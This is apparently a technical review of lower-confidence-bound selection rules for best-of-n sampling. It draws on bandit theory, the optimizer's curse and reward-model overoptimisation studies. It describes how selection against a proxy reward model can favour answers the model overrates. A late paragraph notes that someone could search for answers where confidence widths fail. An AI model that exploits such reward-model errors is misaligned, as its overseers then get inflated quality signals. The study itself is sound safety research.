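# Lower-confidence-bound rules for best-of-n sampling with learned reward models

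## Best-of-n sampling and why the winning score is too high

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model generates n answers to the same prompt, a second network scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The method is also called rejection sampling or reranking. Developers use it in training too. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that Llama 2 was trained partly on answers selected this way.

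The scores are estimates, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high, even when each one is right on average. A known response is the lower-confidence-bound (LCB) rule, which subtracts a margin for uncertainty from every estimate before comparing them. The rule comes from decision analysis and the theory of bandits (problems in which a gambler has to find out which of several slot machines pays best). It is less clear whether it also works when the options are texts and a neural network supplies the estimates.

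### From comparisons to a winning answer

The base model is the language model that writes the candidates. For each prompt it gives every possible answer some probability, and sampling twice normally yields two different texts. It has usually been through fine-tuning on instructions already; "base" means only that selection starts from it. The true reward is the quality that someone actually wants from an answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give as examples agreement with human preference, acceptance by a proof checker and success on a set of software tests. At the moment of choosing, nobody knows the true reward. A reward model stands in for it: a trained network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score. The whole procedure then has three steps:

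1. Draw n answers independently from the base model.
2. Compute the reward model's score for each.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

Most reward models start out as language models. Developers remove the part that predicts the next word, put in a layer that outputs a single number, and train the network on comparisons, in which an annotator sees two answers to one prompt and marks the better. To turn such verdicts into scores they use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It ties the difference between two scores, s(a) and s(b), to the probability that the annotator picks answer a:

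P(a beats b) = exp(s(a)) / (exp(s(a)) + exp(s(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(b))))

Equal scores give a win probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log P(winner beats loser). The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the network scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this loss as the default objective for reward models trained on pairwise preferences.

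The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt would change none of the probabilities. A single score therefore has no absolute meaning. For this reason, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each reward model's scores so that the base model's answers averaged zero before comparing the reward models.

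The verdicts are also noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators agree 60 to 75% of the time, and that its reward models picked the preferred answer in held-out pairs about as often. This accuracy is an average over ordinary pairs, but best-of-n selects the highest-scoring answer. At n = 64, nearly half of the winners come from the highest-scoring 1% of the base model's answers. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fault confined to that 1% can determine the outcome while barely changing the average.

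### The winner's error

An answer's score is its true reward plus the reward error. An answer can score highest because its true reward is high or because its error is large and positive, and the score alone does not show which.

If three answers each have a true reward of 0 and their scores are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, each score is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. The winning score therefore overestimates the chosen answer's true reward by about 0.85 on average.

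The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler used this example in 2006 to introduce what they called the optimizer's curse. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces it with their figures for longer lists, in which the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 1.03 standard deviations with four options and 1.54 with ten. This average keeps growing with n, but more and more slowly, and reaches about 3.24 at n = 1,000. That is below √(2 log n), the classical upper bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies to best-of-n.

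The winner's curse does not depend on normal distributions or on options of equal value. Let W be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. W's estimate is at least as high as B's, and W's true value is at most B's, so W's error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large as B's. B is fixed before any estimates are made, so if the estimates are unbiased, B's error averages zero and W's error averages zero or more.

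The effect is smaller when the options differ in quality. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the best option wins 73% of the time and the winner's estimate is 0.54 too high on average. The 2006 paper gave this figure as 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the mistake to their simulation, and the corrected figures shrink much more slowly as the options move apart. Errors shared by all the candidates also make the effect smaller, because only the part of the error that varies between candidates contributes to it. If a reward model overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and selection adds nothing to the error.

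### Measuring how strongly best-of-n selects

The number n is an awkward measure of selection strength because going from 1 answer to 10 changes the output far more than going from 991 to 1,000. Researchers usually report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model instead. Each answer has a ratio between its probability under best-of-n and its probability under the base model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers best-of-n returns, and it is zero when selection changes nothing.

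A short calculation gives its size. Rank everything that the base model might write by score, and let u be the share of that output which scores no higher than a given answer. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between u = 0 and u = 1. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws must all fall below it. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives log n − (n−1)/n, and in general

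KL divergence ≤ log n − (n−1)/n

with natural logarithms, so that the unit is the nat. The bound is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Every doubling of n adds less than 0.7 nats and doubles the bill. Coste and colleagues stopped at n = 12,500, about 8.4 nats, where generating and scoring the answers to 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 hours of computation on a data-centre graphics processor.

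Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers give as an equality, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample to equality is a model with two equally likely answers, one scoring 0 and the other 1. At n = 4, best-of-n returns the better answer 15 times out of 16, and the divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The formula is nearly exact when the base model is unlikely to repeat an answer in n attempts, which is usual for long free-form text but not for multiple-choice replies.

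*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) found that on safety and summarisation tasks, best-of-n came close to the largest gain in reward that any method could reach at a given KL divergence. Three common methods of training the model to increase reward fell well short of that limit.

### True reward rises, then falls

An inflated score matters mainly because the true reward sometimes starts to fall as n increases, even while the score keeps rising. This is called overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, were the first to measure it carefully.

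Human judgements on thousands of answers per prompt would have cost too much, so "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. Its scores defined the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90% of those labels. Best-of-n then selected the answer with the highest proxy score, and the gold model scored that answer. As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then declined.

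Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold reward with

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The peak lies at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain has gone at twice that distance, which means at four times the KL divergence. In terms of n the decline is slow: a curve that peaks at n = 64 would be back at the base model's level only near n = 890,000. They chose the formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its forecast in a run up to 60,000.

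Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. The gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence when the base model had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) followed the same design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best gold reward at any n grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

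Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find that accuracy rises and then falls as n grows, including Huang and colleagues' work on grade-school mathematics and Gui and colleagues' on code generation, but the pattern is far from universal. Gui and colleagues also examined public collections of answers that covered several subjects with checkable answers and many reward models. Failures at the top of the score range were rare, and all were in code. In a separate experiment on harder mathematics problems, the clear decline came when the researchers hid the question from one of the reward models. Accuracy then peaked at n = 4 and fell six percentage points by n = 256.

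The optimizer's curse alone does not explain such a fall. Suppose that true rewards and errors are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any lead in score is then true reward. The highest-scoring of four answers scores about 1.5 above the average answer, and 0.7 of that is true reward. With 1,000 answers, the lead is about 4.6, including 2.3 of true reward, so the overestimate and the real gain have both roughly tripled. Gao and colleagues concluded that their reward models' errors must follow some other pattern, and they mainly suspected answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after the extra length has stopped helping.

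Even with normal distributions, accuracy can fall as the number of candidates grows if the errors differ in size between good and bad answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains that wrong answers may have lower scores on average but more variable ones. Correct answers then tend to win when there are few candidates, because their average score is higher, but with many candidates some wrong answer gets an extremely high score and wins.

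### The rule to be tested

An LCB rule replaces step 3 of the procedure. Each answer gets a second number, its width, which stands for how uncertain its score is, and the rule returns the answer with the highest value of

LCB = estimate − λ × width

where λ, the penalty weight, sets how much caution to apply. With λ = 0 the rule is ordinary best-of-n. The name comes from statistics: if an estimate has a normal error with mean zero and the width is its standard deviation, then the estimate minus 1.645 widths lies below the true value 95% of the time.

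Suppose one answer scores 3.0 with a width of 1.5, and another scores 2.6 with a width of 0.4. Best-of-n returns the first answer. Subtracting λ times the width, with λ = 1, gives penalised values of 1.5 and 2.2, so the lower-confidence-bound rule returns the second. The choice switches at λ of about 0.36, so which answer is returned can depend as much on the penalty weight as on the scores.

For the three equally good answers with standard normal errors, the rule does not change which answer wins, because all three have the same width and their scores are lowered equally. The winning score is less inflated, but the user of best-of-n sees only the answer. The rule can improve the answers only when widths differ between candidates and those with larger widths tend to be overrated.

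In a bandit problem, the gambler can pull the same lever repeatedly, and the confidence interval narrows as results accumulate. A language model's answer is usually a text that nobody has scored before, and scoring it again with a fixed reward model gives the same score. The interval's width therefore has to come from another measure of uncertainty, and the lower-confidence-bound rule works for best-of-n sampling only if that measure is large for the answers whose scores are most inflated.

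## Lower-confidence-bound rules in decision analysis and bandits

Decision analysts usually have an estimate of the uncertainty in each valuation, which best-of-n sampling lacks. For example, a consultant who values an oil field can usually also say how far off the valuation might be. Subtracting a multiple of that uncertainty is one of decision analysts' remedies for the optimizer's curse, but Smith and Winkler recommended a different one.

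### Shrinking an estimate or subtracting from it

They proposed treating each estimate as a noisy measurement and combining it with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believed about the option's true value before seeing the estimate. Bayes' rule turns the two into a posterior distribution, and the analyst chooses the option with the highest posterior mean. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate has an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation w, then

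posterior mean = m + (estimate − m) × τ² / (τ² + w²)

The fraction at the end lies between 0 and 1, so the posterior mean lies between the prior mean and the estimate. The noisier the estimate, the closer the posterior mean is to the prior mean, an effect statisticians call shrinkage.

Shrinkage removes the expected disappointment because an option's posterior mean is its average true value across all the cases that would have produced the same estimates. The analyst's choice depends only on those estimates, so this also holds for the chosen option, and the surprises cancel out over many decisions. Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean also gives the highest average true value for every possible set of estimates. If the prior and the error distribution are right, no other rule, including the LCB rule, can do better on average.

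That proviso is the weak point, and Ben-Haim asks where the analyst is supposed to get these distributions. The analyst can use a hierarchical model to estimate the prior's mean and spread from the whole set of estimates. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler took this approach and that a second team published a similar analysis a year later. If the analyst overestimates the spread, part of the curse remains. Suppose ten options have true values with a standard deviation of 1 and errors of the same size. The top estimate then averages 2.18, and the true value of that option averages half as much. An analyst who believes that the true values have a standard deviation of 2 will shrink the estimate by only a fifth, to an average of 1.74, which is still 0.65 too high.

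The LCB rule needs only widths and a penalty weight λ, not a prior. For three pairs of options, the table compares the LCB rule with λ = 1 to shrinkage using a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Option | Score | Width | Posterior mean | Score − width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| B | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| C | −1.0 | 2.0 | −0.20 | −3.00 |
| D | −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.73 | −1.10 |
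| E | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| F | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.83 | 1.70 |

B has a higher raw score than A, but both shrinkage and the LCB rule choose A. The two rules disagree about C and D. C's low score is so noisy that it carries little information, so shrinkage moves C most of the way back to the prior mean of 0 and chooses it over D. The LCB rule subtracts the full width and ranks C far below D. If the prior is right, C is the better choice on average.

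A disagreement like the one over C and D matters little for best-of-n with many candidates, where the contenders have above-average scores. But the rules can also disagree about high scores, as with E and F. For a given width, shrinkage removes a fixed proportion of a score's lead over the prior mean, while the LCB rule removes a fixed amount. An answer with a width of 1 and a score of 10 would lose 5 points under shrinkage and 1 point under the LCB rule. With this prior and λ = 1, the LCB rule takes more off any score below 2, whatever the width.

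If all the widths are equal, shrinkage multiplies every score's distance from the prior mean by the same positive fraction, so it leaves the ranking unchanged, as the LCB rule does.

Ben-Haim also describes a remedy that uses no probabilities and leads back to the LCB rule. It assumes that each true value may lie up to h widths away from its estimate. An option's worst case is then its estimate minus h widths, which is its lower confidence bound with λ = h. If an analyst needs a value of at least q, h can rise to (estimate − q) / width before the option's worst case falls below q. How much caution makes sense therefore depends on q. For q = 1, option A tolerates an error of 2 widths and option B only 1.07. For q = 1.9, A tolerates 0.2 widths and B 0.47, so the noisier option becomes the safer one.

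### Choosing an arm from a fixed record

Bandit theorists have formulas for the width and proofs of how well the rule works. In the usual bandit problem the gambler keeps playing, and an optimistic rule does well. The gambler pulls the arm (the machine) with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB), which is the estimate plus the width. If that arm is poor, the extra pulls soon reveal it. Best-of-n is closer to the offline version, in which the gambler has to choose one arm from a fixed record of past pulls and can't correct an overestimate by pulling again. Researchers call the cautious approach to such problems pessimism, which means acting on a low estimate of value where data are thin.

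Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, illustrate the danger of the greedy rule, which picks the arm with the highest average reward. In their example, one arm always returns 1/2, and several others return 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose the record contains 990 pulls of the good arm and one pull of each of ten others. There is a 94% chance that at least one of those ten pulls returned 1, in which case the greedy rule chooses an arm with an average of 1. More data on the good arm would not help. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that the greedy rule can lose almost 0.3 per choice on average even when the best arm accounts for over 90% of a long record.

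Their LCB rule subtracts a width that depends on the number of pulls. For rewards between 0 and 1 it is

width of arm a = √( log(2A/δ) / (2Nₐ) )

where A is the number of arms, Nₐ is the number of times arm a appears in the record, and δ is the accepted probability that any of the intervals fails. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded random draws can stray from its expected value. An arm that nobody has pulled gets an estimate of 0 and a width of 1.

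With δ = 0.001, the good arm in the example has a width of 0.07 and a lower bound of 0.43. An arm with one lucky pull has a width of 2.24 and a lower bound of −1.24. Another arm would need at least 16 pulls to overtake the good arm, even if every pull returned a reward of 1.

The proof that the rule works is short. Suppose that every arm's true mean lies within one width of its estimate. Then

true mean of the chosen arm
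≥ estimate − width, for the chosen arm
≥ estimate − width, for the best arm
≥ true mean of the best arm − 2 × width of the best arm

The first and last steps use the intervals, and the middle step holds because the rule chose the arm with the highest lower bound. The regret, which is the best arm's true mean minus the chosen arm's, is therefore at most twice the best arm's width. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, call this inequality a folklore result and note that it holds whatever the structure of the problem.

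The bound on the LCB rule's regret does not depend on the interval widths of arms other than the best, so any number of badly measured arms can be added without loosening it, as long as their intervals are valid. The same reasoning bounds the greedy rule's regret by the width of the best arm's interval plus the width of the chosen arm's, and the chosen arm may have been pulled only once. In the example, the LCB rule's regret is at most 0.14. The greedy rule's bound is 2.31, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

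What matters is how much of the record concerns the best arm. Let C be 1 divided by the share of pulls that went to it on average, so that C = 2 means half. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the bound

regret ≤ 4 √( C log(4A/δ) / N )

for a record of N pulls with standard normal noise, with probability at least 1 − δ. With C = 2, ten arms, 10,000 pulls and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.15. Having 1,000 arms instead of ten raises it only to 0.19. But if just 1% of the pulls went to the best arm, the bound for ten arms would be above 1.

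Rashidinejad and colleagues showed that when the gambler knows only that C does not exceed some value of 2 or more, no rule can guarantee an average regret that shrinks faster than √(C/N). The LCB rule is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor. If the best arm is known to have more than half of the pulls, however, the gambler does better to ignore the rewards and choose the arm with the most pulls. The expected regret then falls exponentially as the record grows. No setting of δ makes the LCB rule optimal in both situations.

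This happens because a heavier penalty makes the pull counts matter more and the rewards less, until the LCB rule returns the most-pulled arm. Similarly, an extreme penalty weight in best-of-n would select the answer with the smallest width, whatever its score. Rashidinejad and colleagues found a better result for contextual bandits, in which the gambler sees a situation before choosing, much as a language model sees a prompt. With two or more possible situations, the LCB rule is optimal up to logarithmic factors for every value of C.

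### When optimism does just as well

The apparent advantage of pessimism in these results depends on how one compares rules. Xiao and colleagues studied a family of rules in which each arm's index is its average reward plus α/√Nₐ. A negative α gives an LCB rule, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule, which favours the least-tested arms. Unless |α| is very large, all these rules, including the optimistic ones, have the same worst-case regret up to a logarithmic factor, and no other rule can do substantially better.

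Xiao and colleagues fix the number of pulls of each arm and let any arm be the best. In the worst case, the best arm may have only a few pulls, which give any formula little information about it. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the best arm has at least a given share of the pulls. Both results are correct, but this assumption favours the LCB rule by excluding the cases where pessimism does badly.

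Whether the LCB rule or the optimistic rule picks a good arm can depend on which arms have been well tested. In a simple example, some arms give high rewards and others low, and there is plenty of data on some arms and almost none on the rest. If the well-tested arms include a high-reward arm and no low-reward ones, the LCB rule picks a high-reward arm, while the optimistic rule picks a barely tested low-reward arm. If the well-tested arms are exactly the low-reward ones, the LCB rule picks one of them and the optimistic rule picks a high-reward arm.

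The LCB rule needs only one good, well-tested arm, while the optimistic rule needs data on all the arms that are worse than some good arm. Xiao and colleagues calculated how often the LCB rule has the better regret bound when the well-tested arms are chosen at random. It does so at least 99.6% of the time when five of ten arms are well tested, but the guarantee is only at least 50% when one of two is. In their simulations, which measured regret itself, the LCB rule also did best on nearly all problems once there were many arms.

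Best-of-n usually has many candidates, which favours pessimism. But the calculation assumes that how well an arm has been tested is unrelated to how good it is. If the best answers to a hard question tend to be unusual, they will have wide confidence intervals, and the LCB rule will tend to pass them over. Using the rule for best-of-n therefore relies on the reward model being able to score at least one of the good answers reliably.

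Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule comes close to the best possible regret on every problem. Their proof uses two mirrored problems with two arms each, where the first arm is better in one problem and the second is better in the other. A rule that favours the better arm in either problem almost never errs on that problem. No single rule can match both of these rules, and on at least one problem the ratio of its regret to that of the rule favouring the better arm grows without limit as the record gets longer.

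They do find one criterion that singles out the LCB rule. It compares regret on each problem with the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value for someone who already knows which arm is best. The LCB rule's regret stays within a slowly growing logarithmic factor of that difficulty on every problem, while the greedy and optimistic rules' regret does not. This standard is reasonable for someone who wants good results whenever there is enough data to estimate the best option's value well. It gives no reason to prefer the LCB rule to shrinkage for someone who has a credible prior and cares about average results.

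### Choosing an option and reporting its value

A lower confidence bound can be used both to choose an option and to report a minimum value for it. *Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) covers both uses together. In its setup, an analyst recommends an option and provides a certificate, which is an upper bound on the loss that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. When higher values are better, the certificate amounts to a lower bound on the option's true value.

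Options A and B from the table have scores of 2.0 and 2.6 and widths of 0.5 and 1.5. If their errors are independent and normal, the analyst has to subtract 1.95 widths from each score for both lower bounds to hold at once 95% of the time. An analyst who recommends B for its higher score can then guarantee only −0.33, compared with 1.02 for A. The LCB rule picks the option with the highest lower bound, so its guarantee can never be lower than the one for the top-scoring option if both use the same intervals.

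Andrews and Chen applied this to routing queries among language models using noisy estimates of quality. They found that a model with a lower but more precise estimate sometimes had the better guarantee.

They also proved that any certified decision can be matched or improved by forming some confidence set and choosing the option with the best worst case inside it. This theorem does not favor the LCB rule over the greedy rule, because it does not specify which confidence set to use. The greedy rule also has this form, with a set that gives every option the same width. That width has to be large enough for the noisiest option, so one badly measured option can lower the guarantee for all the others.

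Guarantees are useful when the analyst's client has a safe alternative. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, the alternative has a known loss of 0.4, and the client accepts the recommendation only if its loss is certified at the 95% level to be at most 0.4. Andrews and Chen show that the client's expected loss is then at most 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6, or 0.43. For best-of-n, the alternative might be to decline to answer. Even confidence intervals of equal width would then affect the choice, because penalizing every candidate makes declining more attractive.

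A guarantee on regret can lead to a different decision from a guarantee on value. Suppose a job-training programme has an estimated benefit of 1 and a standard error of 1. Its 95% lower bound is −0.64, so an agency that wants a guaranteed benefit will reject it. The two-sided 95% interval runs from −0.96 to 2.96, so running the programme could lose up to 0.96, while rejecting it could forgo a benefit of up to 2.96. An agency that wants to limit its worst-case regret will therefore run it. Andrews and Chen show that under this criterion the agency should follow the greedy rule, which is to run any programme with a positive estimate, whatever the confidence level.

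*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates choosing an option from reporting its value in randomised experiments, such as tests of rival web pages. Suppose the winner's estimate is 2.6, its true mean is 1.5, and the best option's true mean is 1.8. The estimate overstates the winner's value by 1.1 and the best option's value by 0.8. The difference between these errors always equals the regret from choosing the wrong option, here 0.3. Lowering only the reported number can bring both errors closer to zero, but it does not change the regret.

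In their simulations, the uncorrected averages were best for choosing a treatment whenever the treatments differed at all. They were also best for reporting the winner's value when the differences were large. When the treatments were similar, the least biased reports came from cross-fitting, which chooses a winner on one part of the data and estimates its value on another.

Regret is also the relevant measure in ordinary best-of-n, since the user receives the answer without its score. But the success of uncorrected averages in this study is not evidence against LCB rules. Its basic model gives every treatment the same variance, so with groups of equal size, all the confidence intervals have the same width and a penalty based on width could not change the choice.

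### Conditions for the rule to work

The bandit proof assumes that the widths are large enough to cover the actual errors. An arm's average reward is unbiased, so its width only has to cover noise and can be calculated from the pull count. A predictive model's output can be biased as well as noisy. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a programme that matches refugees to cities, in which no policy could produce more employment than random assignment. Evaluation with a predictive model nevertheless gave estimated gains of around 60%. These estimates remained large and stable under bootstrapping, which repeats the analysis on resampled data.

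Bastani and colleagues also constructed examples in which the overestimate can be arbitrarily large even though the model is accurate on held-out data and the analyst uses separate samples for choosing and evaluating. The bias comes from a model that is too simple or from regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its data too closely. A width based on variation between resamples would not account for this bias. Reward models are also predictive models, so they can have the same problem.

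Confidence bounds that are valid for each option separately can fail for the selected option, because selection favors options whose values are overestimated. If 64 equally good options have independent normal errors of the same size, there is a 96% chance that the winner's true value lies below its individual 95% lower bound. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, explain the standard solution, which is to make the intervals hold for all options at once, including whichever one wins. The simplest method divides the accepted failure probability by the number of options and works regardless of how the errors depend on one another.

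For normal errors, making a 95% lower bound hold for all options at once raises the multiplier from 1.645 standard deviations for one option to 3.16 for 64 and 3.89 for 1,000. A fixed penalty weight therefore gives less confidence as n increases. With heavy-tailed errors, the multiplier has to rise much faster.

For the LCB rule to reverse the ranking of two answers, the difference in their widths times λ also has to exceed the difference in their scores. If all widths lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and λ is 1, the rule can reverse only score differences smaller than 0.2. Equal widths normally leave the ranking unchanged. *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (Ishikawa and Tamano, 2026) describes one exception, for rules that assign medical treatments when the recorded outcome may overstate the benefit. Subtracting the same allowance from every outcome can still change the ranking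 if some reduced outcomes would fall below zero and are counted as zero instead.

The last condition is that nobody deliberately chooses the errors. In the offline problem above, the noise in the record does not depend on the rule the gambler will apply to it; bandit theorists treat payouts set by an opponent as a separate problem. Suppose a reward model's widths fail for one in every 1,000 of the base model's answers. Four random draws will include such an answer about 0.4% of the time. But someone with access to the reward model and a way to check answers could go through 10,000 of them, find about ten failures and submit only those. The widths would then be wrong for every submitted answer, although they would still be as reliable as before for ordinary ones.

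## Building a confidence bound when no answer can be tried twice

In best-of-n, each candidate answer corresponds to a bandit arm, and the reward model's training comparisons correspond to the fixed record of past pulls. But a candidate is normally a new text that does not appear in the record, so its pull count is zero. Rashidinejad and colleagues' formula would then give every candidate an estimate of 0 and a width of 1, so the LCB rule could not distinguish between them.

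Rescoring an answer adds no information, because the uncertainty lies in the reward model's weights. The training comparisons are finite and noisy, so many other settings of the weights would fit them almost as well. If all those settings give an answer nearly the same score, the data determine its score well, but if the scores vary widely, the confidence width should be large.

One way to estimate this spread is to train several reward models as an ensemble. *From Curiosity to Caution* uses a measure of novelty instead. The width of the confidence bound can also come from a single reward model, with an exact formula in the simplest case.

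### Similarity in place of a pull count

Suppose a list of d numbers, φ, describes each answer, and the score is a weighted sum of these features, θᵀφ. For a language model, φ can be the numbers that the network computes just before its output layer. Suppose also that annotators rate single answers, that the true reward really is a weighted sum, and that each rating adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Let Σ be the sum of φφᵀ over all rated answers, a d × d matrix that records how often each combination of features occurred. Fitting the weights by least squares gives

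estimated θ = true θ + Σ⁻¹ × (sum of φᵢ × noiseᵢ)

The last term has covariance Σ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹. A new answer's score is off by φᵀ times that term, and the standard deviation of this error is

width = √(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ)

If every arm has its own feature, Σ contains only the pull counts and the width is 1/√Nₐ, as in an ordinary bandit. If answers share features, rating one answer also narrows the interval for others.

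For example, let the two features be length and detail, each coded +1 for above average and −1 for below. If they have the same sign in 98 of 100 rated answers and opposite signs in the other two, Σ has 100 on its diagonal and 98 − 2 = 96 elsewhere.

| New answer | Features | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Long and detailed | (1, 1) | 0.10 |
| Twice as far above average on both | (2, 2) | 0.20 |
| Long, with average detail | (1, 0) | 0.36 |
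| Long, with little detail | (1, −1) | 0.71 |

The ratings show how much length and detail together add, but not how much each adds alone. With λ = 1, the LCB rule subtracts 0.6 points more from a padded answer than from a detailed one. Gao and colleagues suspected padded answers of causing overoptimisation.

### What comparisons can and cannot reveal

Annotators usually compare answers instead of rating them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a verdict depends only on z, the features of one answer minus those of the other, so Σ must be a sum of zzᵀ terms. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, weights each term by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that one answer wins. An evenly matched pair gets a weight of 0.25, while a pair in which one answer has a 99% chance of winning gets about 0.01. Adding a small positive number to the diagonal of Σ keeps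 it invertible.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example of what comparisons between answers leave undetermined. One prompt has two answers, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is z = (0, 1), so comparing them gives information about only the second weight. If Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the comparisons plus 0.01 on the diagonal, the two scores have widths of 10.05 and 10.00, but their difference has a width of only 0.995. An LCB rule with λ = 1 that uses the two separate widths lowers the first answer's lead by 0.05, although that lead is uncertain by about 1.

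Comparisons between candidates cannot expose an error common to all of them, but such an error does not affect the ranking either. The relevant width is therefore that of a lead:

width of a's lead over b = √((φₐ − φᵦ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φₐ − φᵦ))

If two scores each have a width of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a width of 0.45. Treating the errors as independent would give 1.41.

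Zhu and colleagues subtract a reference vector from every answer's features. Each answer's penalised value is its lead over the reference minus λ times the width of that lead. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. The reference affects which answer is chosen. If it is itself a candidate, its lead and width are both zero, so the LCB rule returns it unless another answer's lead is more than λ times its width. The method also gives no guarantee about absolute quality, so comparisons between answers cannot show when declining to answer would be better than returning the best candidate.

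With m comparisons and d features, Zhu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² m)) × width of the best answers' lead over the reference

where the width uses Σ averaged over the comparisons. As in the bandit problem, only the data relevant to the best answers matter. The number γ is about 1/5 if scores lie between −1 and 1 and about 1/150 if they lie between −5 and 5. With such a wide range, annotators can be almost unanimous about a pair, and their verdicts reveal little about the size of the gap.

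They also constructed a case with four possible answers in which the greedy rule's average regret stays at 0.1 or more however many comparisons there are, while the pessimistic rule's regret shrinks as 1/√m. The theorem does not specify the constant factor, so it does not provide a penalty weight for practical use.

### The cost of covering every candidate

For n random draws from the base model, intervals that hold for those n answers at once are enough. With normal errors and 95% confidence, the multiplier needed for this is only 5.33 even for a million candidates. Zhu and colleagues instead cover every possible answer at once, by requiring the true weights to lie in an ellipsoid around the estimated ones:

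(θ − estimated θ)ᵀ Σ (θ − estimated θ) ≤ q²

An answer's lowest score under any weights in this ellipsoid is exactly its estimated score minus q times its width. Taking the worst case over plausible weights therefore gives the LCB rule, with q as the penalty weight.

To contain the true weights 95% of the time, the ellipsoid needs a multiplier q that grows with the number of features, from 2.45 with two features to about 46 with 2,048. When q is 46, a difference of 0.1 in width outweighs a lead of 4.6 points, and the rule mostly returns the answer with the smallest width. The much smaller multiplier for n candidates is justified as long as the candidates do not depend on the reward model's errors. If the reward model is used to search for answers, only the ellipsoid still gives a guarantee.

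### Pessimistic best-of-n on real answers

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) applies the linear formula to best-of-n. To allow for differences between annotators, its model also multiplies the gap between two scores by a reliability factor that depends on the annotator's age, education, experience with language models and other characteristics. Estimating this factor from the same comparisons makes the widths somewhat larger.

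Their theorem bounds the average regret of the chosen answer relative to the best of the n candidates, and this bound shrinks with √m. The penalty weight in the proof is large enough for the ellipsoid to contain the true weights, so it is not the 1.96 used in a 95% interval for one answer. The published bound also contains a slip. The proof bounds the regret on each prompt by a multiple of the width of that prompt's best answer, so the overall bound should use the average of these widths. The formula instead uses the width of the average feature vector, which would be zero if two equally common prompts had best answers with opposite features.

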